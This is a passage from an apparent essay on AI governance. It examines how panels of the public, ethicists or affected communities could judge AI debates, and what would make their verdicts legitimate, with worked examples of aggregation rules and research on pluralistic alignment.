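A developer could test for self-interest by changing who stands to lose. For example, the same parents could judge a debate in which an adult daughter asks how to read her elderly father's messages because she fears someone is cheating him out of his savings. Parents who would help the worried father but not the daughter may be protecting their own privacy. But they may also have a good reason, since the elderly father is a competent adult, so the test can suggest self-interest but not prove it.

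### What affected people know: STELA

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, tried to draw on the knowledge of people whom developers rarely consult. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, held eight online focus groups with 44 members of four historically marginalised communities in the United States: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and nine people who identified as Latina, Latino or Latinx.

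Experts listed themes of toxic speech aimed at each community. A language model then generated conversations between a user and a chatbot on these themes, and the researchers chose borderline examples. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again anonymously.

Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Merging similar rules left 38, which outside experts checked against the participants' original statements.

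Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules and three sets written by developers into ten categories. The table shows what share of each set falls into seven of these categories. Some rules fall into more than one.

| Kind of rule | Claude (Anthropic) | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Be impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
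| Be helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Be factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Be honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Respect human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

Some participants noticed things an outsider might miss. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry had made them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant worried that such a hasty answer could discourage people who needed the money from applying to university. In another, the chatbot blamed the "digital divide" for the shortage of African Americans in technology. A participant called this only partly correct, because states "don't provide the same services to black schools".

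This gives some support to the epistemic argument, but the researchers compared the communities with developers, not with the general public. In Collective Constitutional AI, a broad sample of Americans also put more emphasis on objectivity than Anthropic had, so the demand for impartiality may be common among the public rather than particular to marginalised groups. Differences between the four communities are hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Impartiality made up 24% of the Latina/o/x groups' rules and 14% of the women's, but that is five rules compared with three.

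The choice of topics also matters. Participants discussed toxic speech, which probably helps explain why none of their rules fell under human rights, the category that includes privacy. A developer would find little in them about the daughter's messages. Bergman and colleagues say it is still unknown whether rules written with communities prevent more harm than rules developers write themselves. Later work has extended the approach to other settings, such as health chatbots. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes an evaluation of these chatbots in which communities and subject experts jointly develop the categories and judgments.

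No published study appears to have given the same AI debates to an affected group and a general sample. Such a study could show how far the two arguments for affected panels diverge. Suppose 60% of a general sample would help the father, compared with 25% of teenagers. The researchers could ask the teenagers what the debaters had left out. One might point out that a girl who knows her father reads her messages will switch to an app he doesn't know about. The researchers would then rerun the debate with these points included, let both sides respond, and show it to a new general sample.

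If support for "help" fell to 40%, the teenagers' contributions would account for 20 points of the 35-point gap. The remaining 15 would probably come from different interests or values. Interviewing teenagers before the debate would be enough to address the first 20 points. Only the moral argument would justify giving them votes as well.

### Divided, opposed and absent groups

Members of an affected community may disagree. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their four communities are large and varied, and some of the women objected to a reply about the pay gap because it overlooked women without children. In the prognosis example, the affected community includes patients and relatives, though only the patients are dying. A developer could reserve seats for each group and publish their votes separately.

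Two affected groups may also have opposite interests. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose pollution blows into Bolivia. If both countries vote together on the pollution, 30 million Peruvians who want to protect jobs can outvote 10 million Bolivians who breathe it. Giving everyone affected a vote would then leave the Bolivians no better off.

The father's case has the same problem. If a panel has two parents for every teenager, as many households do, 52% will vote "help", but if the two groups have equal numbers of seats, only 45% will. The majority depends on how the developer divides the seats, which the all-affected principle doesn't settle. For the pollution case, Stilz suggests a regulator might do better than a vote, provided both sides are represented and can contest its decisions. A developer could similarly let parents and teenagers present their concerns to a panel of other people,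 or even give teenagers a veto.

An organisation's spokespeople are often easier to recruit than its members, but the two may disagree. Someone who campaigns for children's privacy probably cares about it more than most children do. Lagerspetz thinks representation counts as a form of participation only if people can authorise their representatives, and few teenagers have chosen anyone to speak for them.

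Bergman and colleagues had a partial safeguard against this. After experts had chosen the themes, the researchers asked the first focus group from each community what was missing and used the answers to prepare for the second. A developer could also ask a random sample of community members to judge some of the debates their spokespeople judged, and see whether the two groups vote alike.

Some affected people can't judge a debate. In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) argues that only agents can have a vote, and that many of those with interests at stake are not agents. He would protect them by limiting what voters may do.

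A sixteen-year-old can follow a debate, so the main obstacle to including her is recruitment. Researchers often need a parent's consent, and the fathers who most want to read their daughters' messages may be the least willing to give it. Nineteen-year-olds could serve in her place because they remember being sixteen, though they have less at stake.

A six-year-old would need an adult to vote on her behalf, and so would people who haven't been born. Lagerspetz accepts that such proxies may improve decisions, but denies that they give the unborn a part in making them. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people living several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. He says this goes against the received wisdom. A chatbot's developer may not need to settle the matter, because it can repeat the vote.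 In ten years, today's six-year-olds will be able to judge the father's debate themselves, if the developer is still willing to change the answer.

### Extractive and cosmetic participation

Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can be extractive, meaning that a developer uses a community's knowledge to improve technology that mainly benefits the developer. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) also ask who should benefit most from participation and warn that organisations can co-opt it. Participation can also be cosmetic, with people consulted mostly for appearances, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*.

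Bergman and colleagues say that STELA was not fully participatory. Participants received $150 each, but they didn't write the rules or fully control the study's materials. A separate review checked the rules against the law, human rights and safety practice. The researchers left the review's recommendations out of the published rules, but they report some conflicts between what experts advised and what participants wanted, and they think developers should sometimes side with the experts.

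Teenagers on a debate panel would have even less influence if they could only choose between two answers somebody else had written. They could help write the question and the answers, which would also address Carens's concern about restricted options. The vote is worth holding only if the result would change what the developer does. The developer could show this by announcing beforehand what it will do if the panel votes "help" and if it votes "refuse".

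Extraction is harder to rule out. Verdicts on the father's debate could help train a judge model for many other products, including one that parents buy to monitor their children. Paying the teenagers and getting their consent wouldn't necessarily make this fair. As Carens says of migrants who accept jobs with few rights, "Desperate people will agree to almost anything." The developer could agree with the panel on which systems the verdicts may train. It could also let members withdraw their verdicts before training begins, since a verdict's influence is hard to remove from a finished model.

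## What would make a panel's verdict legitimate

Suppose teenagers get seats on the panel that judges the father's debate but lose the vote, so the chatbot now helps parents read their children's messages. A decision procedure is legitimate if it gives people in the teenagers' position a reason to accept an answer they still think is wrong. Being outvoted isn't much of a reason, because the developer decided how many parents to invite.

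### Correct, fair, popular or legitimate

People sometimes call a decision legitimate to mean that it is right, that it treats everyone fairly, or that hardly anyone objects. The dying patient's case shows that a decision can have all these qualities without being legitimate. Suppose three of the developer's engineers informally decide that the chatbot will tell any patient who asks. Even if this is the right answer, that doesn't entitle them to decide for patients who have never heard of them. The decision may also be popular, perhaps because the public assumes that doctors made it.

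A well-run panel, following rules everyone accepted beforehand, might decide that the chatbot should tell the family and not the patient. That decision could be legitimate and still be wrong. It could also be unfair in its effects, since nobody would be told if the patient had no relatives, and most people might hate it.

In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. These requirements are separate, so a panel might help with public justification and still reach an unfair result.

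Popularity is the easiest of these to mistake for legitimacy, because a developer can measure it with a survey. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, show that it may take little to win acceptance. People tend to see a machine's legal decisions as less fair than a human judge's. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, the researchers tested whether adding a human would close the gap. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to a seminar notice from NJB, a Dutch law journal, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

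The human reviewer eliminated the gap, even with minimal review. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

Even a brief review can be worthwhile because it leaves a person who can answer for the decision, and participants may reasonably have valued that. But their acceptance didn't depend on how carefully that person had looked, which determines whether she catches mistakes. The gap in acceptance also closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, so a developer that reported average approval could miss the people who remained unconvinced.

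A developer could exaggerate a human panel's role in judging debates without saying anything false. It could truthfully describe a chatbot as "judged by 1,000 members of the public" even if the panel decided only 200 debates and a judge model decided the other two million. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls a related risk "alignment-washing". Annotators who apply a developer's list of principles have wide and mostly unexamined freedom to decide which principle matters more, so the list can give a false impression that the system follows it.

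### Who takes part, how it runs, what results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the people's participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, including whether it is open and accountable. She argues that wide participation and good results can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Although a good process can't replace either, a secretive or corrupt one discredits both.

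The table applies the three sources to the three kinds of panel.

| Panel | Who takes part | How the procedure runs | How good the results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | Strong, because any member of the chosen population could get a seat. Weaker if most people decline. | Strong if outsiders can check the lottery. Weak if judges can only vote and can't raise points of their own. | Resembles what an informed public might choose. May overlook what only a small group knows. |
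| Professional ethicists | Weak, because the public neither chose them nor could join them. | Strong on giving reasons that others can examine. Weak if they share the same training and its blind spots. | Strong at catching bad arguments. Nobody has shown that their verdicts are more often right. |
| Affected community | Strong for those with most at stake. Weak for anyone outside the boundary the developer draws. | Strong at raising missed considerations. Weak if one side has more seats in a dispute between two groups. | Strong on practical consequences. Weak on how a decision affects people outside the group. |

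Results may not settle which panel is best, because people who disagree about whether a patient should hear her prognosis will also disagree about what counts as a good result. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine two attempts to show that letting affected people decide works better than deferring to experts. One relies on the claim that people know best what is good for them. Its defenders have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and to show that experts are biased and the public isn't.

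The other is Condorcet's argument for large groups. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters of expert rule can use it too, by letting only experts vote. Its assumption that there is a correct answer also fits poorly with the usual reason for consulting the public, which is that nobody is sure what the answer is or whether there is one.

Results can still count against a verdict, however good the panel was. A developer could ask bereaved relatives a year later whether how the chatbot handled the prognosis had done harm. If most relatives of each outlook said yes, that would be a reason to reopen the verdict.

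Steingrüber and Baum also consider two objections to expert rule that don't depend on its results. One is that it gives some people illegitimate authority over others. The other, which they find more promising, is that it lets some people illegitimately coerce others. An AI system seldom gives orders, but it often limits what people can do. Steingrüber and Baum's example is a shopping assistant that won't buy meat. If the user can easily go to another assistant or to a shop, she hasn't been coerced, just as a bowling club doesn't coerce its members with a dress code. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, whoever chose its rules has coerced her. To turn this into a case for public panels, a defender would have to show that such coercion is possible, that it would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid it in some other way.

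They doubt that any of these four steps is easy. For the last, supporters of expert rule could keep several AI systems with different values on the market, so that nobody depends on one. This would protect the father, who could leave a chatbot that refused him, but it would make things worse for his daughter, because he needs to find only one that agrees. Choice between products protects users, while much of the case for panels is about protecting people who aren't users.

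### Principles people could accept as fair

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020), the best-known account of what AI developers owe to people who disagree, argues against trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Gabriel thinks any existing theory is very unlikely to contain the whole truth, since each either has implications that strike most people as badly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even if someone did find the truth, he argues, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone. He relies on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. A developer that built in one moral doctrine would therefore be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it.

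Gabriel asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles without moral agreement. He starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and considers three ways to proceed.

1. **Overlapping consensus.** People with different beliefs may support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support.
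2. **The veil of ignorance.** Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.
3. **Social choice.** A rule combines people's views, or people discuss and vote. Voting has the advantage that people have actively endorsed the result, which Gabriel thinks can make principles binding in a way that a good justification alone cannot.

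None of them settles the father's case. Almost everyone agrees that his daughter has some right to privacy, but they disagree about when he may override it. Gabriel reports a similar problem in 84 AI ethics documents. A review found that they converged on five principles, including privacy, but differed substantially over what those principles meant. Behind the veil, someone who didn't know whether she would be the father or the daughter would have reasons on both sides. A vote would produce an answer, but we would again have to decide who should vote.

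Gabriel later developed the argument with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle* (2025). They reject two common targets for AI systems: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Presenting the work at the University of Oxford, Gabriel said that neither gives enough guidance when a system deals with many parties, and that the usual justifications for them are the wrong kind because they neglect the need to justify a system's behaviour to those it affects. On the new account, the right principles are those that fair processes produce. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a position between the two papers, favouring principles that result from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse.

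This makes legitimacy depend more on how people decide than on what they already agree on. That seems to help panels, because a verdict on a contested question will never match everyone's values, but it might still come from a fair process.

### Can a contested verdict meet that standard?

According to Gabriel's 2020 paper, a good process would favour no party arbitrarily and include everyone willing to cooperate. The principles it produced would be concrete and lasting, and would leave few gaps. It would also allow for the possibility that most people are morally mistaken, as they have been before.

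Debate verdicts have the advantage of addressing concrete cases. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, and cites findings that in a substantial portion of the data used to train models on people's preferences, the principles conflict or don't favour either reply. Somebody has to interpret them, and a panel that has read the best case on each side is a reasonable candidate. But the need for interpretation also limits what the panel can claim, because people who agreed to "respect privacy" and "be helpful" didn't thereby agree to whatever the panel decides when the two conflict.

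A developer might therefore train only on answers that nearly everyone accepts. Steingrüber and Baum warn that this may leave a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to regulate a system properly. If the developer adds rules to fill the gaps, the worry about coercion returns. In the dying patient's case, almost everyone may accept "ask how much she wants to know", but they may disagree about what to do once she says she wants to know everything and her son begs the chatbot to keep quiet.

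At that point, either the family-first judges or the autonomy-first judges will lose. A loser can still accept a verdict as fair, as people accept lost elections, if she could have agreed to the procedure before knowing how it would turn out. Before agreeing, she would want to know how often people like her will lose. Suppose a panel is 55% autonomy-first and 45% family-first, and the two groups vote as blocs on 100 questions. Under majority rule, the family-first judges lose all 100. If the developer instead draws one judge at random to decide each question, the family-first judges can expect to win 45. The less popular answer would then win nearly half the time, which many people would think is too often, but a permanent minority has a good reason to reject a rule under which it never wins.

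The strength of people's claims matters, not just the number of wins. John Broome holds that fairness depends on that strength, and *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk listed by AI & Humanity, applies his view to alignment between people with different values and unequal claims. On that view, a verdict could be unfair to the patient if nine relatives who dread an awkward conversation outvoted her.

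Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing moral judgments, training on human feedback, and Constitutional AI. They conclude that, on morally controversial questions, none of these training methods provides enough evidence that the answers are right or makes them politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for getting values into a machine, and that any of them can be used with values chosen democratically or undemocratically.

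The reply is fair for Constitutional AI, where people can settle the text before training begins. It works less well for debate, because the panel's votes choose the answer and train the system at the same time. Most of the decisions that shape those votes also look technical, such as how long the debaters may speak and how to combine the results.

A contested verdict can perhaps meet Gabriel's standard because of how people reached it, even if not everyone could accept its content. Its legitimacy would then depend heavily on who designed the procedure.

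### The appointment problem

A landlord could set up a tribunal for tenants' complaints, with honest members chosen by lottery from the whole neighbourhood. But if the landlord also chose which complaints they heard, hired the lawyers for both sides and decided how to count the votes, the lottery would not convince tenants that the tribunal was independent.

A developer that runs a debate panel controls the process in ways that even a perfect sample would not correct. It decides whether to sample its users or the whole country. It writes the question, and it can leave out the one that some people most want to ask, such as whether a product for monitoring teenagers should exist. It supplies both debaters, often copies of its own model, and chooses between majority voting and averaging. Afterwards, it decides whether to train on the result, as OpenAI decided which of the changes suggested by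 its survey to adopt.

A developer can also get the verdict it wants without interfering with any panel. If the public is evenly divided, a randomly drawn panel of 101 people will favour "tell" about half the time. If the developer quietly convenes five such panels, there is about a 97% chance (1 − ½⁵) that at least one will favour the verdict it wants, and it can publish only that one.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the problem isn't only technical. He borrows the term "principals" from economics for the people an AI system acts for, including the company and its users, and extends it to people the system affects. A system can be transparent and do exactly what its designers specified, yet still serve some principals in ways that harm others. He thinks the useful question is whether the system is aligned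 enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. When a developer appoints a panel, one principal chooses who will answer that question for the others.

Handing these choices to somebody else also raises what Steingrüber and Baum call the bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, for example that every vote should count equally, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. Voting on the procedure would not avoid the problem, because that vote would need a procedure too.

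### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish the rules before anyone votes. The rules would specify the population, the quotas, the questions, the instructions to the debaters and the voting rule, and would commit the developer to using the first panel it draws. In the example with five panels, this cuts the chance of a convenient verdict from 97% to 50%. The developer could still choose rules it expects to work in its favor, such as sampling its own users, and outsiders could see this but not change it.

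An outside body, such as a regulator or a parliamentary committee, could make the choice instead of the company that profits from the answer. The body would need more control than the outside organisation had in the Brussels citizen jury, where the researchers still influenced the question and the witnesses. Someone also has to appoint that body. If a legislature does, the chain of appointments leads back to elections, which many citizens already accept for reasons unrelated to AI. That is a sensible place to stop within one country, but it doesn't much help a chatbot's users in other countries, who had no vote.

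Appeals matter because people need a way to reject a verdict. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that an AI system's summary of a population's views is legitimate only if people can endorse or reject it on reflection. LaCroix similarly wants affected communities to be able to contest decisions and reshape them. For a debate verdict, this would mean publishing it in a form the daughter could understand, letting her appeal even though she isn't a customer, and giving whoever hears the appeal the power to order retraining.

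An appeal on procedure can be settled by checking facts, such as whether a debater invented a statistic or whether the panel met its quotas. In an appeal on the substance, a second panel has to answer the same question, and somebody has to appoint that panel too.

Repeating the debate before a new panel gives the losers another chance. If a new panel judges the father's debate every two years, the teenagers have a reason to keep arguing, and a verdict that rests on a widespread moral mistake needn't be permanent. But someone has to set the interval, and the new panel may not be independent of the old verdict. After two years with a chatbot that helps parents read their teenagers' messages, people may see this as normal.

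None of the four remedies ends the regress. Gabriel accepts that the regress is a threat, and follows the economist Amartya Sen in holding that no system for combining people's values will be perfect, so designing one is an art. Elections have the same problem, since no fair vote decided who could vote in the first one. But the remedies can change who makes the last unexamined choice. An outside body does the most to take that choice away from the developer. Publishing the rules leaves it with the developer, so a developer that does nothing else becomes easier to criticise but gives the outvoted teenagers little reason to accept the result.

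### Interested publics instead of disinterested samples

Some critics would reject the panel rather than repair it, because they think random selection and deliberation are the wrong model of democracy for AI. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that this model depends on individuals setting aside their interests and reasoning their way to agreement. It appeals to engineers, they say, because it promises democracy without a struggle for power. In their view, people form their political opinions in groups, and they accept defeat because they expect to bargain again and may win next time. A panel that meets once and disbands gives people no reason to expect another chance.

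They propose building on what the philosopher John Dewey called publics. A public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and organise to deal with it. One of their examples comes from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, about an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The weight the algorithm gave to factors such as age could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but they had to make room for patients and donor families. Reaching a compromise took ten years, and most of those involved could accept it, though not everyone was happy with it.

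Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and child-care providers. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members and some others supported the ruling. The organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday. The coalition could easily have split, but after difficult talks it stayed together and helped pass a large package of social legislation the following year.

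These cases show that people with opposed values can keep accepting joint decisions if they have a lasting relationship, but not that such relationships are common. Farrell and Han say that ISAIAH isn't typical, and that civic groups in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to power. Organised publics also favour people who can organise. This disadvantages teenagers, who grow out of the problem, and dying patients, who can't spend ten years negotiating.

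The evidence against citizens' assemblies is also mixed. Farrell and Han point to France, where President Macron's attempt to use them to counter public discontent appears to have failed. Ireland's assemblies fared better, perhaps because the whole electorate then voted in referendums. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites research finding that more people are willing to deliberate than is commonly assumed, partly because they are dissatisfied with ordinary politics. That willingness may not mean much in practice, since few people accept an invitation to an assembly.

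The two models can also work together. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, agrees that a society settles its values through political conflict and negotiation, but wants that process to include more public deliberation. Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast for clarity, and they allow citizen juries a "subsidiary role".

They are right that a debate panel can't negotiate a compromise like the one in the kidney dispute, where each side gave something up. A judge who has to choose between "tell" and "withhold" can't offer the family a day to prepare in exchange for the patient's right to hear the news. Patients' groups, family carers and hospital staff could negotiate such a rule before any debate takes place, and the debaters could then argue about how it applies to a particular patient. A rule that took years to negotiate would have to outlast many versions of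 the chatbot. The developer would need to train each new version on it, and the groups would need a way to check that this had been done.

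## Combining panels and recording their disagreement

A developer that doesn't want to rely on one panel could convene all three and combine their verdicts. In the prognosis example, 55% of the lay panel, 70% of the ethicists and 40% of the affected community's panel chose "tell". The developer needs a rule for counting votes within each panel and another for combining the panels, and the choice of that second rule can reverse the result.

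| Rule | How it works out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the panels with equal weights | (55 + 70 + 40) / 3 = 55% for "tell" | Tell |
| Follow the majority of panels | Two panels out of three favour "tell" | Tell |
| Pick the answer whose lowest support is highest | "Tell" never falls below 40%, "withhold" falls to 30% | Tell |
| Require 60% on every panel | Neither answer reaches 60% on all three | No label |
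| Give the affected panel a veto | 60% of that panel reject "tell" | Withhold |
| Keep three labelled splits | 55%, 70% and 40% | Whoever deploys the system decides |

### Pools, thresholds and vetoes

Pooling gives 55%, the same result as if each of the three panels had come out at 55%. Someone who saw only the pooled figure wouldn't know that most of the affected community's panel wanted the opposite.

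Equal weights are also less neutral than they look. If the lay panel has 1,000 judges and the ethicists' panel has 50, equal weights give each ethicist 20 times the influence of a lay judge. If the developer had not invited the ethicists, the other two panels would have averaged 47.5%, a majority for "withhold".

A group with a third of the weight may also get its way much less than a third of the time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which considers rules that a system applies repeatedly, describes earlier work that averaged the rules two groups would each have chosen. In some cases, the averaged rule's rankings almost never agreed with the minority's. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports a related argument about offensive posts. If the people a post targets are a minority of those labelling it, the majority label may be systematically wrong, and modelling the targeted group's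 ratings separately recovers information that the majority vote loses. This is a reason to record the affected panel's votes separately, even if the developer pools them later.

The first three rules in the table all choose "tell". From lowest to highest, support for "tell" on the three panels is 40%, 55% and 70%, while support for "withhold" is 30%, 45% and 60%, so "tell" is ten points ahead at every step. No rule can choose "withhold" here if it treats the panels alike, treats the answers alike, and never counts extra support against an answer. To get "withhold", the developer has to decide that the affected community's panel matters more than the others.

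The veto makes that decision explicit. With only two answers, blocking one means choosing the other, so the veto gives the affected panel the whole decision. It also makes that panel's make-up matter more. If relatives hold most of the seats, they can block "tell" even if every patient on the panel wants to know. A third answer, such as asking the patient how much she wants to know, makes the veto less drastic because the other panels can still choose between the remaining two.

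Requiring 60% support on every panel avoids overriding any panel, much as group-aware consensus does on Polis. But the patient still needs a reply if a panel falls short. Irving and Askell thought that inaction was usually a safe fallback when people disagree, but a chatbot that says nothing about her prognosis has withheld it, so a high threshold favours withholding.

Keeping three labelled splits preserves the conflict and leaves the choice of how to combine them to whoever deploys the system, such as a hospital. The hospital may know its patients better than the developer does, but it may also prefer whichever answer brings fewer complaints. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), which examines AI systems that recommend one option to a group, separates applying a rule correctly from having the authority to choose it. If nobody specifies a rule and the system still produces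 a single recommendation, that output also depends on a rule nobody was asked to choose. A hospital that installs the chatbot without choosing a rule would therefore get the developer's or the model's default.

### Chain of Alignment: public aims, expert rules

A developer could give each panel a different job instead of asking them all the same question. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Chain of Alignment*, using chatbot replies about mental health. They worried that people judging replies mix up what they want with what they predict. Someone may want a person in a health crisis to survive but choose the more dangerous reply because she knows little about medicine, so two people who want the same outcome can vote against each other.

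The process had five steps.

1. About 300 members of the US public discussed what a chatbot should achieve, what it should avoid and which values it should respect. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental-health experts improved the drafts.
3. About 300 members of the public voted on them. An objective survived if more than 75% of people supported it overall, and more than 66% in every group by age, religion, political party and so on.
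4. Experts helped write between nine and 27 rules for each of three types of mental-health question, and assessed whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
5. GPT-4o scored the chatbot's replies on how well they followed the rules. Rules that the experts thought more helpful counted for more.

For example, one objective was that the user should avoid acting impulsively, and a rule to serve it forbade unsolicited advice, such as telling someone to break up with their partner.

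At least 96% of the public supported each final set of objectives, with a margin of error of two percentage points, and support was at least 92% in every group. When experts rated 65 replies directly against the objectives, their ratings correlated at 0.841 with the scores from the rules, where 1 would be a perfect match. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that 65 replies is few. Their sample of the public was also unusually keen on AI. Only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national poll.

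The near-unanimity comes partly from the method, because the vote removed objectives that divided people. It also reflects the subject, since few people would oppose getting help quickly to a suicidal user. Konya and colleagues say they looked for the public's shared will, and they leave conflicting wishes to future work.

In the prognosis case, the public would probably accept two objectives, letting the patient plan her remaining time and sparing her avoidable distress. Experts could then assess how often hearing a prognosis helps patients plan and how often it distresses them. Debate could help with this too, because the question is largely factual, and the experiments suggest that debate improves people's answers to such questions.

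But somebody still has to weigh planning against distress, and Chain of Alignment uses a formula to do it. A rule's score on an objective is the share of experts who think it will help minus the share who think it will hurt, and the rule's weight is the average of its scores across the objectives. Suppose the rule "answer a direct question about prognosis" scores 0.8 on planning and −0.6 on distress. Its average is 0.1, so it counts slightly in favour of telling. If the public had approved two objectives about distress, and the rule scored −0.6 on both, the average would be −0.13 and the rule would count as harmful, even though nobody had changed their mind about planning or distress.

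### Three targets for pluralistic alignment

The combined verdict also depends on what the developer wants the system to do with disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets for systems that reflect more than one set of values, and each target needs different data from a panel.

**A range of reasonable answers.** Under Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of opinions people consider acceptable, the system presents every reasonable answer. A panel has to supply possible answers and say which ones are reasonable, and the developer needs to set a minimum level of support for an answer to count as reasonable. If the minimum is 25%, "tell" and "withhold" both qualify on all three panels, so the choice of panel doesn't affect the result. If it is 35%, the ethicists would exclude "withhold".

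This suits the son who asks whether to hide his mother's prognosis, because the chatbot can explain both views to him. It doesn't work for his mother, because a chatbot that tells her there are good arguments for keeping her prognosis from her reveals that the news is bad. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a system presents a poorly supported view as if it were as good as the others. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give a range of answers, whereas an earlier method needed several community-specific models and another to summarise their answers.

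A **steerable system** answers from whichever perspective someone selects. The developer needs verdicts labelled by outlook or group, and enough of them to learn how each group judges new cases. It must also decide which perspectives to offer and who may select one. If the worried father controls the setting, he will probably choose the parents' perspective, and the teenagers' verdicts won't affect the reply he gets. Sorensen and colleagues add that broad labels can reduce a group to a stereotype.

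A system can be trained to give each answer as often as a population would. This needs verdict splits from a representative sample of a named population, so a panel of ethicists would work only if ethicists were the population to match. A chatbot trained this way on the lay panel's verdicts would tell 55% of patients and withhold the information from the other 45%. Two patients could then get different replies to the same question, which few people would want from a hospital.

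Matching a distribution makes more sense for a model that judges in place of a panel, because its verdicts should split as the panel's would. Developers can't assume that an ordinary chatbot's verdicts will. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. For nearly every model, the training widened the gap between the model's answers and people's. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and those of the US public rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

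### Training on disagreement

Recent experiments have tested whether it helps to keep individual judgments instead of a majority label. None used debate verdicts, but the same choice arises with them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of combining the ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity of the models' replies compared with no training.

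| How the researchers handled disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Part of the advantage could come from having more training examples, since each reply had about three ratings. But averaging did almost as well with only one label per reply, so the amount of data can't fully explain the advantage. Having too little data may well explain why keeping only the replies that all raters agreed on worked poorly, since that method discarded roughly 85% of the replies.

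The same experiment allows a rare comparison between the effect of choosing raters and the effect of choosing a rule for combining their ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The rule mattered more than gender here, as the gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority was 0.084, more than twice as large. But gender is a rough guide to moral outlook, and Ali and colleagues found a lot of disagreement within each gender. Lower toxicity also isn't evidence that a model represents its raters' views fairly.

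Other results are less consistent. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes a competition entry that used 366 Indonesian questions about values, each answered by five people. Accuracy was 65.1% when the researchers trained on majority labels and 68.9% when they trained on all five votes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, found that learning from disagreement reliably changed the models' overall match with annotators in only five of 16 comparisons. Some models matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and marked more comments as contested than the annotators had.

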